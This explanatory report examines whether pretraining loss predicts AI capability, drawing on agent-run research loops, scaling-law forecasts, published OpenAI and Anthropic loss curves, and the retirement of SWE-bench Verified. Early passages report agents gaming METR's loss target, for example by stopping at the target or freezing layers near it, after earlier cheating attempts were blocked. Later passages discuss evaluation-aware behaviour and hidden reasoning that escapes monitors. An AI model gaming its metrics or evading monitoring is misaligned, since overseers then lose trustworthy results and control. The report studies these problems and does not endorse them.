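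A loop that measures loss on the same validation text hundreds of times could also favor changes that happen to suit that text, though this effect should be small if there is enough text. On 20 million tokens, the luckiest of 700 useless changes would seem to improve loss by about 0.0003 nats because of the choice of text, and by about 0.0045 nats because of seed noise at the speedrun's level. Rerunning the best version with new seeds is therefore more urgent than testing it on new text.

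Agents can also fit their code to the target number. In METR's test, some solutions stopped training at the first check where the loss reached the target of 3.28 nats, and one froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR regards these as a special case of reward hacking. The speedrun's maintainer considered some of the techniques reasonable but would reject the agents' versions as too brittle.

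METR had seen agents try to cheat on early versions of the task and had already blocked the cruder methods. In the final set-up, protected code controlled the timer and calculated the loss from the model's raw predictions, so an agent could not simply report a lower loss.

### From small models to larger ones

Experiments that use little compute require small models, so it matters whether their results carry over to larger ones. Kahn reports that Karpathy's plan for large laboratories is to have many agents tune small models, then move the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales. The *autoresearch* changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, though both are tiny by the laboratories' standards.

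Other settings have also failed to transfer from a smaller model to a larger one. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, on a 12-layer model and settled on about half a million tokens. A batch size of a million tokens worked better for a 26-layer model. Karpathy then wrote a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. The nanochat documentation now requires any leaderboard entry to be principled enough to work across model depths.

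*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer at five model sizes. Its agents searched for rules for choosing training data. Each rule had to select about 14 million of ClimbMix's 553 million documents. To score a rule, the system trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model, each with a different seed, on a sample of the selected documents. One set of searches aimed for the lowest loss and another for the highest CORE score. Together they produced 1,200 rules.

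The best rule from the loss searches picks a third of the documents at random. For the rest, it draws documents in groups of three, adds some random noise to their scores, and keeps the one with the best score in each group. The score favors varied wording, typical length and text that a small reference model finds easy to predict. Predictability counts for less when the wording is repetitive, so the rule doesn't fill the training set with boilerplate.

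Meng and colleagues then trained models of each size on the selected data, with three seeds each. The table compares the two best rules with a random selection of the same size.

| Parameters | Bits per byte: random | Bits per byte: loss rule | Bits per byte: CORE rule | CORE: random | CORE: loss rule | CORE: CORE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
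| 286M | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.143 |
| 537M | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| 897M | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| 1.3B | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.273 |

The loss rule's small advantage in bits per byte disappears by 897 million parameters. The CORE rule has a worse loss than random selection at 125 million parameters, a better one at the next three sizes, and a worse one again at 1.3 billion. Anyone choosing between the rules by their loss on the small model would have picked the wrong one for the 897-million-parameter model. At 1.3 billion parameters, both rules have higher average CORE scores than random selection, but Meng and colleagues say the CORE gains are not statistically significant.

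At every size, both rules achieve lower loss than three data-selection methods designed by people. But random selection also beats those three methods. One likely reason is that the validation text also comes from ClimbMix, so filtering makes the training text less similar to it than a random sample would be. When the agent can choose the training data, lower loss therefore partly reflects similarity to the validation text.

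All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. METR warns that what matters when training a model with 124 million parameters is likely to differ greatly from what matters above 100 billion. An idea from the speedrun can still be useful at a much larger scale, as Muon was, but people developed Muon, and no agent's contribution to the speedrun has a comparable record.

### How much of it is new?

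Some critics of *autoresearch* told Karpathy that it had merely rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied on Hacker News that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet. But he conceded in the same discussion that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to something like tuning settings, and "Autotune" had been an early candidate for the project's name.

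The specialist study gives both sides some support. Its agents rewrote attention code, changed training objectives and borrowed techniques from published work, which a search over a fixed list of settings could not do. The shared log clearly helped them, although ordinary tuning methods also learn from past results. But according to the study, the agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

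METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had found. The estimated savings below come from the agents' own runs and do not add up to the gains METR confirmed.

| Change | Model | Estimated saving | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten training and give the final stage a larger share of the steps | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Narrow the short attention window in the final stage | Opus 4.8 | About 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
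| Train past the planned end until the loss reaches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| Use averaged output-layer weights for the final loss check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Good |
| Freeze part of the network close to the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| Prepare training data more efficiently | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer would accept changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, mostly by combining a few settings in different ways. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's improvement to data preparation, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took. People often contribute changes of that kind.

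It is also hard to tell whether an agent has discovered an idea or remembered it. In earlier runs, METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" from later records. GPT-5.5 didn't mention later records, but some of its changes closely resembled them. METR dropped those runs from its main results. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none could describe any, so METR treats the later findings as discoveries.

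## How well does loss predict benchmark results?

Agents have lowered the loss of small models, but these gains matter only if the models also perform better. Lower loss usually comes with better performance across models of very different sizes. But a research loop compares nearly identical versions, and among those, the one with lower loss can perform worse.

### Compression and benchmark scores

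Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that loss predicts benchmark results. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, they tested 31 public pretrained models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths. For each area, they also measured bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte, on roughly 100 million characters of matching text from web pages, GitHub code or maths papers. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

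Huang and colleagues found that average benchmark scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against loss in bits per character. The correlation was −0.93 across the general-purpose models and about −0.94 or −0.95 within each area. However, the loss has to be measured on text that suits the skill being tested. The correlation weakened to −0.62 when they compared maths scores with loss on general web pages.

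Those general-purpose models ranged from about 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a line fitted to such different models may not rank similar ones correctly. Scores typically missed the line by 3.1 points. If those misses are independent and follow a bell curve, a loss gap that implies a 10-point lead identifies the better model about 99% of the time, while one that implies a one-point lead does so only 59% of the time. Versions within one research loop have more in common, so their misses should be smaller, but the gains from one version to the next are smaller too. A narrow range of models may also help explain why Schaeffer and Koyejo found such weak correlations among models that differed mainly in their tokenizers.

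The relationship also looks much weaker after post-training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the scores, where 1 would mean the same order. This is not surprising, because reinforcement learning can raise scores without lowering loss. A weighted loss on worked solutions did no better, at 0.33. A combination of many statistics from those solutions, such as how often the model's top guess matched the next token, reached 0.81. But Patel and colleagues first had to fit that combination to scores on other benchmarks.

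### Forecasting a score in two steps

Developers want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. Small models often score near chance, so many forecasters use the probability these models give to correct answers as an intermediate step in predicting the large model's score.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict the "task loss", meaning the bits per byte of a benchmark's correct answers. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, they use

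$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The second step turns task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Benchmark accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and then levels off. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the constants of this curve separately for each benchmark, using a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large models.

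The predictions were within about 2 points on four benchmarks but off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. The largest errors were on the two ARC science tests, where the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for any given loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy.

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second, because accuracy changes quickly on the steep part of the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its two-step forecasts were very sensitive to errors in predicted bits per byte. One version predicted near-zero scores throughout and missed by 16 to 24 points.

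### Forecasting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the bridge and predict accuracy from training compute *C*:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Suppose a model has a *Q* of 50%, so that −ln *Q* is 0.69, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*. *Q* then rises to 71% after the first increase and 84% after the second.

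The Apple team fitted this law to its smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method on the same models. The direct law also works on benchmarks without answer options to compare, such as programming tests, though its largest error was 5.6 points, on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

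The table shows its errors next to the ladder's, in percentage points. A dash means Krajewski and colleagues did not test that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ladder, 7B model | Ladder, 13B model | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | – |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | – |
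| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |

The ladder extrapolated much further, to two targets that used about 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest small model. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, and found that two steps worked better for MMLU and HellaSwag. The evidence so far therefore favors the direct law over short distances, but nobody has shown that it would beat the ladder over long ones. In a third comparison, Patel and colleagues forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. The typical error was about the same using loss (5.9 points) as using compute (5.5 points).

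Both methods may fail on some benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that scores often stall, fall or jump as models grow. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports that as few as 39% of the tasks in that study scale reliably.

### How a better answer can lose a mark

Multiple-choice accuracy may not improve smoothly even when the loss on correct answers falls smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong answers. The usual scoring software compares only the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and picks the most likely one. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the listed wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't include.

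An example is the question "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?", which has three options. The probabilities below are invented, and they are small because the model could continue the text in many other ways.

| Option | Probability before | Probability after | Share of the three before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 44% | 37.5% |
| Oxygen | 0.015 | 0.040 | 33% | 50% |
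| Helium | 0.010 | 0.010 | 22% | 12.5% |

After more training, the probability the model gives the correct answer rises by a factor of 1.5, so the loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 3.5 nats. But the model has also learned to associate oxygen with plants, and the probability of the wrong answer, "oxygen", rises even more. It overtakes the correct answer, so the model now gets wrong a question it previously got right.

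Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely benchmark scores track training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score, a smoother measure of the same choice, did not restore it.

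The probability of the correct answer is a steadier number than accuracy partly because it leaves out some of what determines accuracy.

### Confidence and perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can get an answer wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. The paper's example is a model that has to copy a string of bits. Suppose the model copies one very long string correctly and with high confidence. For a wide class of Transformers, flipping a single bit of that input hardly changes the predictions, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

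Perplexity averages the loss from this mistake with the losses on thousands of correctly predicted bits. If the model gave the flipped bit a probability of 1%, the loss at that position is 4.6 nats, but over 10,000 bits it adds less than 0.0005 nats to the average.

A second argument doesn't depend on long inputs. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, gets a fraction *a* of them right, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. Its loss is

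$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it can rank models in a different order from accuracy, as in this worked example:

| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its chosen answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Model B has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. Model C would need an accuracy of about 89% to match B's loss. Someone who needs trustworthy probabilities might prefer B, but someone who only wants right answers would not.

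The proof shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues also ran a small test in which they trained a model to classify strings of up to 16 bits by whether they contained an odd or even number of ones, saving copies throughout training. On new strings of similar length, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. If a research loop measures loss on text much like the training text, that loss may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate the model is on the inputs people later give it, which may be less similar.

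### Choosing training data with small runs

A loop can't directly use a forecast for one model to decide which of two changes to keep. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of decision for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They checked how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

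Ranking the datasets by the benchmark accuracy of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which dataset would do better at the largest size for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the errors may have involved datasets too close to rank reliably, because scores at the largest size varied between seeds by as much as 2 points for some datasets. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

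Scoring by the probability of the correct answer helped the smallest models most. With 0.01% of the large model's compute, it got more than 80% of decisions right on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. As the small models approached the size of the large one, accuracy and other scores that take wrong answers into account worked better. That fits Schaeffer's mechanism: very small models gain more from a less noisy score than they lose by ignoring the wrong answers, but the loss outweighs the gain as models get larger.

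Better methods can improve these figures. Patel and colleagues reached over 85% with about 0.001% of the target compute by checking how often the next token of a worked solution was among the model's top five predictions. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models trained at standard learning rates ranked datasets with rank correlations below 0.75. Much lower learning rates raised the correlations above 0.92.

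### When does choosing by loss choose the better model?

Loss predicts benchmark results most reliably when every version of a model trains on the same data and the versions' losses differ by much more than seed noise. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. They tested this on two arrangements of a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. On several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both.

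*autoresearch* meets the first condition, because its agent cannot change the data. But the agent can still reject a good design too early. Lourie and colleagues found that very small models are highly sensitive to their training settings. They needed to try 256 combinations of settings per model size to see accurately how loss improved with scale, and 4 or 16 were too few to see it at all. An agent that tries a new design once, with settings tuned for the old one, may be measuring how well those settings suit the new design rather than how good the design is.

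When the data changes, loss can stop predicting capability, and Lourie and colleagues know of no reliable replacement at small scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text and found that all its runs fell on one curve of benchmark results against loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) altered the training text in seven ways. All seven models had higher average accuracy than the one trained on unaltered text, but ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by accuracy.

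Even when the training data is fixed, a lower loss does not guarantee better benchmark results if the model will be trained further. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. They then fine-tuned each model on reasoning tasks. The table shows which of the values they tried worked best.

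| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a loop that selected models by loss would not have chosen the one that did best after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every candidate would slow the loop down, but a developer could let the agent shortlist a few by loss and fine-tune only those before choosing.

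## What progress does pretraining loss miss?

Beyond fine-tuning, large developers put their pretrained models through long reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses for their models going back several years. Comparing these losses with the models' benchmark results gives a rough idea of how much progress pretraining loss misses.

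### The case for tracking loss

Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining, so tracking progress in AI means tracking progress in prediction. OpenAI therefore scored 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o (2024), 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these are nats per token, as in Raschka's explanation of the chart, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%, and then to 48%.

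In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists Pachocki's other reasons. Pretraining loss summarizes broad ability in a single number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. It can also be measured before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

Unlike a count of computing operations, loss also reflects improvements in training methods. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many outsiders had assumed they took more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to capability than training compute because better algorithms have driven so much of recent progress.

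However, a loss figure doesn't show which abilities a model has. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Loss on the chart also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

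### Equal loss, unequal capability

On 4 December, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own losses. The table shows some of both companies' figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
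| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
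| Anthropic | Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. The index scores also slightly favor Anthropic, because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

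OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. This is a strong argument against using loss to rank finished models, but a weaker one against using it to guide pretraining research, because the two models went through very different post-training. A fair test of GPT-4.5's pretraining would give it the same reinforcement learning as o3 before comparing them. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

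Loss predicts index scores much better among the seven most recent Claude models in the table. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher index score. The exception is the unreleased August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. These models probably had more similar post-training than GPT-4.5 and o3 did. But post-training methods also improved over those months, so the agreement doesn't prove that lower loss caused the higher scores.

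### How fast do models improve at the same loss?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much capability rises over time when loss stays the same. The sample was 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's pretrained base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted an equation of the form

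$$\text{Index} = a - bL + ct$$

where *L* is the loss, *t* is the release date in years, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c* was 6.9, so if two models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the equation predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 9.0.

The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and models at a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models.

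Ivanov is unsure that it carries over, especially if developers under a limit put all their effort into post-training and longer reasoning. The sample also leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models can change the estimate considerably, but 52% remains within the error bars.

The 52% figure is also less precise than it appears, because the 6.9 points come from all 19 models, while the 13.3 points come only from those that set records. Release date also reflects everything besides loss that changed over time, including any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. And because the sample contains only reasoning models, it misses the large gain from introducing reasoning. The Sonnet models gained their 10.5 points in about eight months, or roughly 16 points a year at a constant loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was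 the first of them to offer extended reasoning.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but would take about 11 months at the new one.

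Capability indices show no such break in 2026. Their clearest acceleration came two years earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. The Swedish outlet Techkoll describes it in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts single tokens, but most benchmarks let it write thousands of tokens before answering, so it can try an approach, find an error and start again. Models may differ in how well they use those tokens,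 and one that uses them better will score higher even at the same loss.

This explanation fits a finding, reported by 机器之心, that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning as loss falls. Loss may therefore track what a model can do without written reasoning more closely than what it can do with time to work. But if the two abilities add up, a steady index in 2026 would require gains from working longer to have slowed just as loss began to fall faster. The METR researchers present their account as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than METR's reports.

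In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. Another possible explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. METR examined that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

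Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds this speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. It fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model, it fell roughly twice as fast, at about 0.043 a year, though the rate is lower with Fable 5.2 as the endpoint. Using the unreleased model probably overstates the change, since a released model has usually existed for some time before its release. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit.

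### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

The sevenfold figure depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll reports that METR gets anything from fourfold to tenfold with different fits, and thirteen models leave few data points on either side of the break.

Some of the flat stretch before 2026 may come from a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o used o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. thezvi notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95. That would hide roughly two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. A correction would then make the earlier decline steeper and the later acceleration smaller, but it wouldn't remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

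OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, but random error is unlikely to explain the 0.141-nat fall in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models typically differ by half a nat on each token, the standard error of their average difference is only 0.005 nats even with 10,000 tokens.

A small set drawn from one company's code could still be unrepresentative. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and has pointed out that recent models are trained with more focus on code. These models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov tested this by measuring the open models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the 52% estimate. But losses on individual datasets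 matched less consistently, and OpenAI used a single dataset.

Even if the fall is real, it need not mean that research itself sped up in February 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving those problems let it apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that earlier models had left unused. This would produce a sudden drop in loss even if researchers had been making discoveries at a constant rate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this is the whole story, but treats it as the default unless another explanation proves better.

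### When developers have a reason to report a higher loss

Pachocki proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. Laboratories would not pass a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Under such a limit, a developer would benefit from a loss that made its model look less capable than it was.

Kaplan argues that a developer could easily raise a model's pretraining loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training data. Customers wouldn't mind, because they don't buy models for their pretraining loss. Lowering a capability index would be harder, because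 the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results. In Ivanov's extreme example of the same weakness, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

If the timing of the learning rate can raise the loss without harming the finished model, an agent rewarded for lowering the loss may also be able to do so without improving the model. One of Opus 4.8's largest gains on the NanoGPT speedrun came from giving the final stage of training a larger share of the steps. The contest measures only loss, so its results can't show whether such a gain would remain after reinforcement learning.

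Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining loss to push work into later training, which that loss doesn't measure. Developers could take a smaller base model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. Kaplan considers this riskier than better pretraining, because Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to seek high scores.

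As evidence, Anthropic compared four models that entered post-training together. An automated audit scored their misaligned behavior, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The stronger base models scored better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the test.

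OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors couldn't read it. Kaplan agrees that this is a real risk but expects the models used as monitors to improve as well. Anthropic proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

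## Why do capability benchmarks become disputed?

A capability index measures finished models, which pretraining loss cannot do, but it has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Adding questions would reduce sampling error but would not fix the other faults, which appear even when a program does all the scoring.

Benchmark questions and answers can leak into training data. An answer key can be wrong, or a test program can reject correct work. A benchmark can saturate, meaning most models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Results can depend on the prompt and tools a tester uses. The task may also differ from the work people want done. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI coding from 2024 until early 2026, had all five problems.

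### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in the original SWE-bench (2023) is a bug report or request that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes all of a set of tests the model hasn't seen. Some tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else. Many of the problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem, and published 500 of them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

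By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

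The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One problem from the maths library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.

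The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model was already at 81%. The audit was also better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them comes from the web framework Django. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't mention, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

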